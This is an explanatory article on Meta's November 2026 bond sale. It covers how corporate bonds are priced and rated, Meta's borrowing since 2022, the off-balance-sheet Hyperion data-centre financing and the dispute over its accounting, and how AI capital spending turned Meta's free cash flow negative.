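# Meta's $15 billion bond sale of November 2026

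## How a large company borrows by selling bonds

On 3 November 2026 Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sold $15 billion of bonds in US dollars. It split the sale into five parts, or tranches, each with its own size, interest rate and repayment date. *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the money would help finance Meta's growing investment in infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI), such as data centres and computing capacity.

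Meta makes nearly all of its money by selling advertising to marketers who want to reach the people who use its apps. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that 3.64 billion people use them each day. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, or nearly 98%, came from advertising.

Whether a business like this needs outside money depends largely on its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and networks). In 2025 Meta's operations produced $115.8 billion. The company spent $69.7 billion on property and equipment and $2.5 billion paying down finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. It counts both as capital expenditure, so its free cash flow was $43.6 billion. Meta cautions that this is not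 money left over to spend as it likes. The figure is calculated before dividends, share buybacks and the taxes Meta pays when employees receive shares, which together took about $50 billion in 2025. Rating agencies define free cash flow slightly differently; Moody's, for example, also subtracts dividends.

When free cash flow turns negative, a company can run down its savings, borrow, sell new shares, or rent assets that someone else has paid for.

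### What the buyer of a bond gets

A company that issues a bond promises to pay interest on a fixed sum, the face value, and to return that sum on a set date, the maturity. The yearly interest, as a percentage of face value, is the coupon. The shortest of Meta's November bonds, due in 2031, has a coupon of 5.85%, so someone who holds $1,000 of it receives $58.50 a year and then the $1,000 back. However much Meta earns in the meantime, the holder gets no more than that. In return the holder has a better claim than a shareholder. A company must pay interest but need not pay dividends, and in a bankruptcy bondholders come first, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, explains in a guide for small investors, the SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?*

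Meta's bonds are senior notes, which rank ahead of any junior debt. No particular asset backs them, so holders could not seize a data centre if Meta stopped paying. Meta warned buyers in its *Prospectus Supplement* for a $10.5 billion sale in August 2024 that the contract did not require it to maintain any financial ratios and did not limit further borrowing. Meta remained free to pledge assets to later lenders, who would then be paid first from those assets. Creditors of its subsidiaries, which conduct most of the business, would also be paid first from whatever the subsidiaries own. Anyone who lends for 30 years on such terms is relying on Meta's current financial strength and on its choosing not to borrow too much later.

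The coupon stays fixed while the market price moves, so buyers compare bonds by yield: the yearly return at the price paid, if they hold the bond to maturity and the company pays in full. In the SEC's example, a ten-year bond with a 4% coupon yields 5.31% to someone who pays 90% of face value and 2.84% to someone who pays 110%. With one coupon a year, the price P follows from the yearly coupon C, the face value F, the number of years n and the yield y:

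P = C/(1 + y) + C/(1 + y)² + … + C/(1 + y)ⁿ + F/(1 + y)ⁿ

A future payment's value today is the payment divided by (1 + y) once for each year until it is due, where y is the annual yield investors demand. Meta pays half of each year's coupon every six months, which changes the results only slightly. Suppose the yield investors demand on a five-year, $1,000 bond with a 5.85% coupon rises by one percentage point.

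| Year | Payment | Value today at 5.85% | Value today at 6.85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $58.50 | $55.27 | $54.75 |
| 2 | $58.50 | $52.21 | $51.24 |
| 3 | $58.50 | $49.33 | $47.95 |
| 4 | $58.50 | $46.60 | $44.88 |
| 5 | $1,058.50 | $796.59 | $760.01 |
| Price | | $1,000 | about $959 |

If market interest rates rise by one percentage point, the five-year bond loses about 4% of its value. A 30-year bond with a 7.5% coupon loses nearly 11%, falling from $1,000 to about $893, because its owner receives a below-market coupon for 30 years, rather than five, before getting the $1,000 back to lend at the new rate.

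Traders measure this sensitivity with a number called duration. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, gives investors the rule of thumb that a one-percentage-point change in interest rates moves a bond's price in the opposite direction by a percentage equal to its duration. The two bonds have durations of about 4.2 and 11.8. The actual falls are a little smaller because the rule treats the curved relationship between price and yield as a straight line.

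An investor who never needs to sell can ignore these price swings as long as the company pays, but a fund whose clients may want their money back next month cannot. A long loan also leaves more years in which the borrower's business could weaken or its debts could grow, and investors face that risk even if they never sell.

Even US Treasury bonds carry interest rate risk, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on the subject, but investors consider the US government almost certain to pay. Lenders therefore judge a company's borrowing cost by the spread, which is the extra yield over a Treasury bond of similar maturity. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the Treasury bond yields 5% and the company's bond yields 6.2%, the spread is 120 basis points. The spread compensates investors for the chance of default and for the difficulty of selling a bond that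 trades less often.

A given rise in y lowers a bond's price by the same amount whether it comes from higher Treasury yields or a wider spread. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026) that the longest of the November bonds, due in 2056, carried a spread of 2.2 percentage points, almost 0.9 points more than Meta had paid in April. If Treasury yields don't change, a widening of that size lowers the price of an existing 30-year bond by roughly a tenth.

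### From registration to settlement

A company like Meta prepares most of the paperwork for a bond sale long before the sale. It files a shelf registration with the SEC, which describes the kinds of securities it may sell over the coming years, and adds a supplement with the terms for each sale. Meta used a single registration, with a base prospectus from May 2023, for both the August 2024 sale and a $30 billion sale in October 2025. Once the registration is in place, a company can wait for a day when markets are calm and complete the sale that day.

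The company also chooses the banks that will run the sale. In Meta's August 2024 sale, BofA Securities, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley each took on 27% of the notes, Citigroup took 10%, and five smaller firms shared the rest. The banks' fee was 0.12% of face value on the five-year notes and 0.40% on the 30- and 40-year notes. Fees for the whole sale totaled $31.7 million.

On the day of the sale, the banks announce the tranches and give price guidance, the spread they first suggest for each. They usually set it somewhat high to attract investors. Fund managers reply with orders, sometimes with a minimum spread, such as $200 million at 230 basis points or more. The banks add these up in an order book. If the book fills quickly, they lower the spread, see who drops out, and may lower it again. The spread on Meta's 2056 bonds ended 0.3 percentage points below the first guidance, which saves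 the company $3 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed.

The size of the order book is a poor measure of demand, though news reports tend to treat it as one. Investors can cut or cancel their orders until the banks settle the final terms, and many do so as the spread tightens. The press often reports the peak figure, from when the spread on offer was still wider than the final one. Fund managers also expect to receive only part of what they order, so one who wants $50 million of a popular bond may order $150 million. The more popular the sale looks, the more reason they have to exaggerate. Other orders come from traders who hope to resell the bonds within days.

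The final spread is a much better guide to lenders' willingness to lend to Meta than the ratio of orders to bonds on sale. According to 金融界, orders in November peaked at $58 billion, 3.9 times the amount on sale. In April, orders for a $25 billion sale peaked at $96 billion, or 3.8 times. The ratio barely changed between the two sales, although the spread lenders asked for rose steeply.

Once the spread is final, the banks add it to the current Treasury yield and set the coupon at or just below the total. When the coupon is below the total, the bonds sell for slightly less than face value. Meta's 30-year notes of August 2024 had a 5.4% coupon and sold at 99.601% of face value, so they yielded slightly more than 5.4%. The company and the banks then sign an underwriting agreement, under which the banks buy the bonds and resell them to investors. In 2024 the banks agreed to buy all of the notes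 if they bought any, and kept the right to reject investors' orders in whole or in part. If an investor backs out after the signing, the banks bear the loss. This risk is usually small because investors have already ordered enough bonds to cover the sale when the banks sign.

Settlement, when money and bonds change hands, takes place two business days after the trade date. Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) for the October 2025 sale gives Thursday, 30 October as the trade date and the following Monday as the settlement date. The April 2026 sale also took two business days, with Meta signing the underwriting agreement on 30 April and completing the sale on 4 May. After settlement, investors trade the bonds among themselves, mostly through dealers. Meta did not list its 2024 notes on any exchange, and the banks told the company that they intended to quote prices for the notes but were not obliged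 to.

### Ratings and outlooks

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time. Few investors have time to examine every borrower, so they use ratings, and many also use them to follow rules about what they may own. Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, use different letters for corresponding ratings.

| Moody's | S&P | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | AAA | Highest quality |
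| Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 | AA+, AA, AA- | Very strong |
| A1, A2, A3 | A+, A, A- | Strong |
| Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 | BBB+, BBB, BBB- | Adequate; the lowest investment-grade steps |
| Ba1 and below | BB+ and below | Below investment grade |

At the October 2025 sale, Meta's notes were rated Aa3 and AA-, the fourth-highest rating on each scale and six steps above the lowest investment-grade rating. Bonds rated below investment grade are called high-yield or "junk" bonds, and the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* warns small investors that their higher yields come with a higher risk of default. Many insurers and bond funds are allowed to hold little or no junk debt, so a company that loses its investment-grade rating also loses many of its usual lenders at once.

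One ratio that agencies watch is leverage, which is debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Meta's operating income for 2025 was $83.3 billion, and adding back $18.6 billion of depreciation and amortisation gives $101.9 billion. Its long-term debt at the end of the year was $58.7 billion, a little under 0.6 times those earnings. Agencies adjust the debt before dividing, mainly to include leases. Adding Meta's operating lease liabilities of $25.2 billion would bring the ratio to about 0.8. (A full adjustment would also add the rent back to earnings, which would lower the ratio slightly.) Either way, Meta could have repaid its debts from less than a year's earnings, which largely explains its high ratings.

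A credit rating changes rarely, and only in whole steps. The outlook gives earlier warning by indicating where the agency thinks the rating may go over the next year or two, and can be positive, stable or negative. S&P assigns a negative outlook when it sees at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade. In 2026 it kept Meta's rating at AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative because AI spending might weaken cash flow, according to the Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*. Such a change matters to someone about to lend for decades, even if the rating stays the same, because a later downgrade would probably widen the spread and lower the bond's price.

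### Bonds, shares and leases

Suppose a company like Meta sells $10 billion of bonds with a 6% coupon to build a data centre. Both sides of its balance sheet grow by $10 billion. Its liabilities rise by the amount of the debt, and its assets rise by the cash it receives, which it then spends on buildings and machines. The company owes $600 million a year in interest whether or not the data centre earns anything. Its shareholders keep all the profit from the project, but they also bear any losses before the bondholders do.

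Repayment of the bonds depends much less on the data centre than on Meta's advertising business, because bondholders have lent to the whole company. Meta can therefore borrow for a business with uncertain returns at lower rates than any start-up in the same business could get. If the investment failed on a large scale, the effect on lenders would depend mainly on how much cash it had used up and how much other debt Meta had taken on. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so a 30-year bond can outlast several generations of the equipment it paid for.

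Selling $10 billion of shares would add the same cash to the company's assets but increase its equity instead of its debt. The company would owe no interest and never have to repay the money, but existing shareholders would be diluted. If a company with 100 shares sells ten more, each old share's portion of future profits permanently shrinks by about 9%. New shareholders share in any losses, so they expect a higher return than lenders do. Interest also generally reduces a company's tax bill, while dividends do not, so selling shares is usually more expensive than borrowing. Bondholders benefit from a share sale because the new money ranks behind theirs. In October 2026 Meta launched an offering of $22.5 billion of ordinary shares, together with preferred shares that must later convert into ordinary ones.

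With a lease, a developer raises the $10 billion, often mostly by borrowing, and the company agrees to pay rent. The company bears most of the risk during the lease because it owes the rent even if the machines sit idle. The developer and its lenders bear the risk that nobody wants the building when the lease ends, unless the company has guaranteed part of its value.

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet only when it gains the use of the property. It then records an asset, the right to use the building, and a liability equal to the present value of the rent, discounted as in the bond formula. The liabilities therefore leave out rent that a company has agreed to pay for a data centre still under construction, and an investor has to look for it among the commitments in the notes to the accounts.

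The size of the liability also depends on the length of the lease. At a 6% discount rate, rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years creates a liability of about $9.7 billion. If the company signs for five years with options to renew, and renewal is not reasonably certain, the liability is only about $4.2 billion, even though the company may well end up paying rent on the same building for all 15 years.

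Leasing also changes the cash flow figures. Rent on an operating lease, the ordinary kind, reduces cash from operations a little each year and never counts as capital expenditure. If the company instead buys a data centre with bond money, the full price comes out of free cash flow during construction. Two companies with the same computing power can therefore report very different free cash flow and debt. Rating agencies count leases as debt when they calculate leverage so that they can compare such companies.

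## From Meta's first bond in 2022 to the $30 billion sale of October 2025

Meta went ten years as a listed company without selling a bond. It earned more cash from advertising than it spent on offices, servers and data centres, and saved much of the surplus. It held $40.5 billion of cash and marketable securities in June 2022, according to Caproasia's *Facebook Parent Meta Issues $10 Billion Bond* (2022). Reuters' *Meta raises $10 billion in first-ever bond offering* (2022) noted that Meta had been the only big technology company without debt.

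By that summer Meta had more uses for its cash and less cash coming in. In late July it reported its first year-on-year fall in quarterly revenue. IFR's *Investors like Meta's US$10bn debut bond* reported that David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, forecast capital expenditure of $30 billion to $34 billion for 2022, and that the company had spent $14.7 billion on its own shares in the first half of the year. A share buyback pays cash to the holders who sell and gives each remaining share a larger portion of future profits. Meta's board had authorised another $24.3 billion of buybacks, according to Gulf Business' *Meta makes bond-market debut with four-part offering*.

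### Three smaller sales, 2022 to 2024

Meta opened its first bond sale on 4 August 2022 and raised $10 billion. Silicon Republic's *Meta raises $10bn in its bond offering debut* reported that Meta told investors it might spend the money on capital expenditure, share buybacks, acquisitions or investments. Reuters reported that Meta also wanted to build "a more traditional balance sheet", meaning one with some debt. Meta's expensive project at the time was the metaverse, a set of virtual-reality worlds that Zuckerberg expected to succeed the mobile internet.

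Investors ordered more than $30 billion of the bonds, accepting spreads of 75 basis points on the five-year tranche, 115 on the ten-year, 145 on the 30-year and 165 on the 40-year. Moody's had just given Meta its first rating, A1, and S&P had rated it one step higher, at AA-. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2022) shows that it sold these notes privately, to large institutions and to buyers abroad, without first registering them with the SEC. It promised to offer to exchange them for registered notes within a year. From 2023, Meta used shelf registration, which is quicker.

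The table gives the coupon and the year of maturity for every tranche that Meta sold up to the end of 2025.

| Sale | Total | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $10bn | 3.500% (2027) | – | 3.850% (2032) | – | 4.450% (2052) | 4.650% (2062) |
| May 2023 | $8.5bn | 4.600% (2028) | 4.800% (2030) | 4.950% (2033) | – | 5.600% (2053) | 5.750% (2063) |
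| August 2024 | $10.5bn | 4.300% (2029) | 4.550% (2031) | 4.750% (2034) | – | 5.400% (2054) | 5.550% (2064) |
| October 2025 | $30bn | 4.200% (2030) | 4.600% (2032) | 4.875% (2035) | 5.500% (2045) | 5.625% (2055) | 5.750% (2065) |

In the prospectus for the May 2023 sale, Meta listed the same four possible uses for the money as in 2022. In August 2024 it replaced the list with "general corporate purposes". Neither wording reveals much about how Meta spent the money, because bond money goes into the same accounts as advertising money and can't be traced to particular purchases of shares or servers.

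In the first half of 2022, Meta spent almost half as much on buybacks as it forecast for capital expenditure that year. In 2025 its capital expenditure was $72.2 billion, more than double the 2022 forecast, and most of the growth came from AI. Meta still paid shareholders in 2025, and its dividends, buybacks and taxes on employees' shares together exceeded its free cash flow. It could have funded all of that year's capital expenditure without borrowing if it had paid out much less.

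### The $30 billion sale

On 29 October 2025 Meta (2025) reported that quarterly revenue had grown 26% year on year, to $51.2 billion, while costs had grown 32%. Operating income therefore rose only about 18%. Meta also narrowed its forecast for 2025 capital expenditure from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion and warned that spending would grow markedly faster in 2026, according to Statementdog's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Taiwanese summary of the results call.

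Meta's shares fell 11% the next day. That day it also sold $30 billion of bonds, the largest corporate bond sale of 2025 and the fifth-largest investment-grade sale in US history, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *现金奶牛变负债大户*, 2026). Meta split the sale into six tranches, raising $4 billion each from the five- and seven-year notes, $6.5 billion each from the ten- and 30-year notes, and $4.5 billion each from the 20- and 40-year notes.

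Orders peaked at about $125 billion, beating the record of $120 billion that the pharmacy chain CVS Health set in 2018. They came to a little over four times the amount on sale, compared with a little over three times in 2022. The spreads over Treasury yields are better evidence that lenders were comfortable. They were about 50 basis points on the five-year notes and about 110 on the 40-year notes, roughly a third lower than in 2022, even though Meta borrowed three times as much. The 40-year coupon was still 1.1 percentage points higher than in 2022, but only because Treasury yields had risen by more than 1.6 points.

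The improvement came partly from Meta's own credit standing, since Moody's had raised its rating by one step, to Aa3. It also reflected the wider market, where spreads on corporate bonds had narrowed a good deal since the summer of 2022.

Investors rushed to lend to Meta on a day when others were dumping its shares. Lenders were less exposed than shareholders, who bear losses first, and Meta had ample income to pay its lenders. The coupons on all four bond sales add up to about $2.9 billion a year, or 3.5% of Meta's operating income in 2025.

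Meta also did not need all of the money at once. It was borrowing ahead of spending it expected in 2026 and later. At the end of 2025, it had about $77 billion in cash equivalents and marketable securities, more than the $58.7 billion it owed on its bonds. These holdings gave lenders some short-term reassurance. But more than two-fifths of the debt falls due in 2052 or later, and if Meta spent as it planned, it would use up the holdings long before then.

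### How the Hyperion financing works

Bloomberg's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) reported that Meta raised about $60 billion that month, including the $30 billion bond sale, and that the other half would not appear as debt on its balance sheet. That half was for Hyperion, a data centre campus that Meta had begun to build in Richland Parish, in north-east Louisiana. Meta's partner was Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specialises in private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks. Meta (2025) announced the arrangement on 21 October.

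1. Meta put its land and half-finished construction into a new company, the joint venture. Funds that Blue Owl manages put in about $7 billion of cash and took 80% of the venture. Meta kept 20%, and the venture paid it about $3 billion in cash.
2. The partners agreed to pay for construction in proportion to their stakes. They estimated the cost at about $27 billion for the buildings and for the power, cooling and network equipment that lasts as long as the buildings do. The AI chips are not part of that sum.
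3. Blue Owl's side raised most of its money by borrowing. It sold $27.3 billion of bonds through a special company called Beignet Investor, according to the capital-markets magazine IFR, in IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of them and BlackRock more than $3 billion.
4. From 2029 Meta will rent the whole campus. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew for up to 20 years in all. The rent for the first terms comes to $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. The bondholders' interest and repayments come out of this rent.
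5. Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation, in case it leaves early.

Blue Owl's 80% share of the construction cost is about $21.6 billion, and the bonds raised more than that. The rest presumably covers interest during construction and other financing costs, since no rent arrives until 2029.

Few investors would have lent on these terms without Meta's guarantee. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), but Meta has promised only four years of rent. If it left in 2033, the lenders would depend on finding another tenant for an enormous building in rural Louisiana, perhaps when demand for computing power is weak. Meta therefore agreed to a residual value guarantee, which sets a threshold for the value of each property. The thresholds total about $28 billion for the whole campus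 at first and fall over time. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions hold, it must pay any shortfall between the property's value at that time and the threshold.

Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when the threshold has fallen to $22 billion, and the campus is worth $9 billion. Meta would owe the venture $13 billion. If the campus were worth $22 billion or more, Meta would owe nothing. (Meta has not published the schedule by which the threshold falls, so these figures are only an illustration.)

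If each renewal lasts four years, like the first term, Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, and the guarantee covers all four dates. A final renewal would extend the leases to about 2049, around when the bonds mature. So for almost the entire life of the bonds, Meta owes either rent or compensation for leaving. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee was decisive in setting off a bidding war among lenders.

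Meta described the short leases as a source of "long-term strategic flexibility". They give it an option to leave that the owner of a data centre lacks, but the value of this option is limited because Meta would most want to leave if demand for AI computing collapsed, when the campus would be worth little and the guarantee would cost the most. The option is more useful if Meta wants to move for its own reasons, such as a better site or a new data centre design, while other companies still want the space. Meta has so far shown no sign of wanting to leave. In 2026 it committed more than $50 billion to the site and expanded its planned capacity to 5 gigawatts, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

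### Why the debt stayed off the balance sheet

Three accounting rules keep nearly all of this out of Meta's reported debt. First, a company does not record a lease on an unfinished building until it can use the building, which for Meta's campus will be in 2029. Second, Meta may even then record only the first four years of rent. The third rule depends more on judgment. A company records a liability for a guarantee of this kind only if it will probably have to pay, and Meta recorded nothing because it judged that payment was not probable.

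The third rule decides whether Meta must treat the venture as part of itself and add all of the venture's assets and debts to its own accounts, which accountants call consolidation. For an ordinary company the answer depends on who holds most of the votes. Votes mean little in a venture whose contracts settle most questions in advance, so the rules class it as a variable interest entity and apply a different test. A company must consolidate such an entity if it has both of two things:

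- power over the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance;
- a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

At the end of 2025, Meta put the most it could lose on the venture at $45.95 billion. That figure includes its stake, then worth $1.83 billion, the $12.31 billion of rent and the guarantee of about $28 billion, which leaves roughly $3.8 billion for construction money it had still to pay in. Meta would lose the full amount if it paid for the building, rented it and then left, and the building turned out to be worth nothing.

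Consolidation therefore depended on whether Meta had power over the activities that most affected the venture's performance. Meta decided that these were the activities involved in remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with new tenants and selling properties. Meta manages the construction and the properties but does not control remarketing, so it concluded that it lacked the necessary power and did not consolidate the venture.

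There is a sensible argument for this. As long as Meta stays, contracts fix the rent and few decisions could change the venture's results. The outcome is uncertain only once Meta leaves, and someone else is in charge then. But remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, which Meta alone decides, and that decision can reasonably be regarded as the most important one.

### The dispute over the accounting

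In November 2025, the accounting treatment was attacked by Jonathan Weil, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who had questioned Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed. *Beyond the hype*, a joint article by the accounting newsletters deepquarry and McKenna, recounts that Weil found it implausible that a campus designed around Meta's own AI needs was a general-purpose building that other tenants could readily use. If few others could use it, the power to remarket it would be worth little, which would weaken Meta's argument.

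Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted the accounting and gave Meta a clean opinion on its 2025 accounts. But EY listed the Hyperion decision as a critical audit matter, a label US auditors must use for material items that involved especially difficult or subjective judgments. EY wrote that auditing Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging" because it took judgment to decide which activities mattered most and whether Meta directed them.

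Weil called this a red flag, and IFR called it a warning about a borderline call. deepquarry and McKenna disagreed, arguing that most critical audit matters simply point to complex accounting and that nothing in the auditing standard links them to questionable accounts. They took no position on whether Meta was right. But they found, from incomplete data in February 2026, that only a handful of S&P 500 companies had more such matters than the year before, so a new one deserves some attention. EY seems to have thought Meta's answer was permissible, though another auditor might have disagreed.

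Elizabeth Warren and three other Democratic senators wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 22 January 2026 to ask for a formal investigation of AI debt and the risk it posed to the financial system (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They cited Hyperion as an example of "convoluted and opaque" financing. They argued that it concealed Meta's true financial condition and let the company borrow more than it otherwise could, and pointed out that Meta had announced its $30 billion bond sale only days after the venture.

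Meta publishes the terms of the leases, the size of the guarantee and its maximum loss, so "concealed" is too strong. But these are in a note to the accounts, not on the balance sheet, and investors have to work out what they mean. Moody's made a similar criticism in February 2026, writing that the disclosures of the large data centre builders "may not show the full picture" of their liabilities, IFR reported.

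The senators' suggestion that the structure made room for more borrowing was less convincing. If Meta had consolidated the venture, its debt at the end of 2025 would have been about $86 billion instead of $58.7 billion, or about 0.84 times the same earnings as before instead of a little under 0.6. With debt still below one year's earnings, Meta could certainly have sold $30 billion of bonds. IFR similarly argued that Meta did not appear to be under the kind of pressure that usually drives companies to aggressive accounting, and had gone to great trouble for little benefit.

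The arrangement also cost Meta more, because the Hyperion bonds offered a higher yield than Meta's own. Their price rose by about 10% of face value once trading began. That gave the first buyers a gain of about $2.7 billion on $27.3 billion of bonds, and suggests that the borrower could have paid considerably less interest.

Critics have also compared such deals with the 2008 financial crisis, as The Straits Times did in an opinion article in October 2026. In both cases, companies moved risks off their balance sheets while still promising to cover losses. One large difference is that many of the vehicles that failed around 2008 had paid for long-term assets with debt due within months, and collapsed when lenders refused to renew it. Hyperion's lenders cannot demand early repayment just because they have become nervous. They could still lose money if Meta left and could not honour its guarantee,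 or if they had to sell the bonds after the market price fell.

IFR doubted that other companies could safely copy the deal, since another auditor might not accept such a borderline case. But Meta announced a similar deal in July 2026, a venture with BlackRock for a data centre in El Paso, Texas, with $12.5 billion of debt. Like the earlier one, it had an 80/20 split, four-year leases renewable for up to 20 years and a guarantee of the buildings' value.

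## January to October 2026: spending overtakes cash flow

Besides renting campuses such as Hyperion, Meta builds its own data centres and buys the equipment to fill them. That spending roughly doubled in 2026. In January, Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. It attributed the increase to its existing business and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its AI models. It then raised the forecast with each of its next three quarterly results.

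| Forecast published | Capital expenditure in 2026 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| January | $115–135bn | $125bn |
| April | $125–145bn | $135bn |
| July | $130–145bn | $137.5bn |
| October | $135–145bn | $140bn |

Meta (2026) made the largest change in April, when it raised both ends of the range by $10 billion. In July Meta (2026) raised only the bottom, and it did the same in October. Analysts had reached much the same figure by then. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cited a note by Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who put their average forecast at about $140 billion, over $14 billion more than in April.

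### What the money buys and how Meta hopes to earn it back

Most of the money goes on data centre buildings, servers with AI chips, and the networks that connect them. Meta spends the cash when it pays its suppliers, but deducts the cost from its profits gradually, as depreciation. If $10 billion of servers last five years, they add $2 billion to Meta's costs in each of those years. A company can therefore report high profits while it runs short of cash, and depreciation continues to reduce its profits after it stops buying. In January Meta forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for 2026, around 40% more than in 2025. It expected most of the growth to come from infrastructure, including depreciation and computing capacity rented from cloud companies.

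Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can rent out much of what they build, but Meta does not mainly sell computing capacity. *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026) pointed out that this makes Meta's return on a data centre less certain. Investors asked repeatedly on the July results call whether Meta would start a cloud business, but Zuckerberg gave no specific plan. For now, Meta has to recover the spending through its own products.

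Advertising, Meta's main source of revenue, brought in $63.06 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. It attributes both increases partly to AI. Better recommendations keep people in the apps longer, which makes room for more ads, and better targeting makes each ad worth more to the advertiser.

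Advertising brought in about $13 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, which is good evidence that the business is growing but weaker evidence about the return on AI. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase came from AI and how much from advertisers having more to spend. Much of the capacity Meta is paying for in 2026 is also not yet running, so it can't have contributed.

The newer product is Muse, a personal AI assistant that can carry out tasks for its user. In October Meta also released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable in the world. Meta's management considers Muse Wonder comparable with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at tasks such as programming, according to 杨's article *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购，超半数分配给长期投资者及现有股东* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. On 12 October the site reported that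 Morgan Stanley put the cost of Muse at up to $130 a month per user.

That is far more than Meta earns from the people who already use its apps. Third-quarter advertising revenue came to a little under $6 a month for each of the 3.64 billion people who use them daily. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said on the October results call that Meta planned to make Muse's use of computing power ten times more efficient within a year, and that Muse could be highly profitable within several years. If computing makes up nearly all of the cost, a tenfold improvement would cut Morgan Stanley's upper figure to about $13. Advertising at today's worldwide average would still not cover that, but subscriptions might, as might advertising to users in rich countries, where ads sell for much more.

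### The $25 billion bond sale of 30 April

Meta sold $25 billion of bonds the day after it raised its spending forecast in April, according to Telecomlive's *Meta raises $25 billion in bond sale after lifting AI spending plan* (2026). The sale had six tranches, with coupons from 4.550% on the notes due in 2031 to 6.450% on those due in 2066.

Six months earlier Meta had paid 4.200% on five-year bonds and 5.750% on 40-year bonds. Treasury yields explain some of the increase, but Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reports that nearly all six tranches also carried wider spreads than in October. Orders peaked at $96 billion, lower than in October, though the sale was also smaller.

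Lenders had no obvious reason to worry about the business. First-quarter revenue had risen 33.1%, to $56.3 billion, and beat analysts' expectations, though S&P Global's *Meta postQ snapshot* (2026) found that the higher spending forecast had dampened investors' reaction. Meta held $81.18 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and, as in October 2025, was borrowing before it needed the money.

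The sale took Meta's long-term debt from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.66 billion at the end of June. At coupons between 4.55% and 6.45%, the new notes cost between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion a year in interest. Interest on the new and earlier bonds together came to $4 billion to $4.5 billion a year, or about 5% of Meta's 2025 operating income. Meta could easily afford that, so lenders had more reason to worry about how many more sales of this size would follow.

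### How free cash flow turned negative

Meta's third-quarter results, published on 21 October, showed revenue of $64.60 billion, 26% more than a year earlier. Cash from operations was $32.79 billion and capital expenditure was $34.91 billion, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) set out:

$32.79 billion − $34.91 billion = −$2.12 billion

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
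|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $30.0bn | $31.9bn | $32.8bn |
| Capital expenditure | $19.4bn | $31.1bn | $34.9bn |
| Free cash flow | $10.6bn | $0.8bn | −$2.1bn |

Meta's operations produced about 9% more cash than a year before, but capital expenditure rose by 80%. The quarter was Meta's first with negative free cash flow since its 2012 IPO, according to the market commentator Charlie Bilello, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026).

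Profit fell for a different reason, a settlement with a group of state attorneys general, who had accused Meta of harming teenagers' mental health. Meta (2026) reported that costs had risen 68% and that operating income had fallen 37%, to $12.99 billion. The settlement accounted for about $10 billion of the costs. Meta expects to pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, though the sum depends on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. Because Meta will pay over time, the settlement probably had little effect on third-quarter cash flow.

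Without it, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, about 12% more than a year earlier. Costs would still have grown by about 36%, ten percentage points faster than revenue.

Judging by Meta's own forecasts, the quarter was unlikely to be an exception. Meta spent $85.8 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of the year, so its full-year forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three. It also forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, which is $8 billion to $11 billion more than in the third. Even if all of that increase turned into cash, free cash flow would be between minus $5 billion and minus $18 billion. This estimate is rough, because cash doesn't always change hands in the quarter when Meta books a sale or purchase, but timing alone could not easily close a gap this wide.

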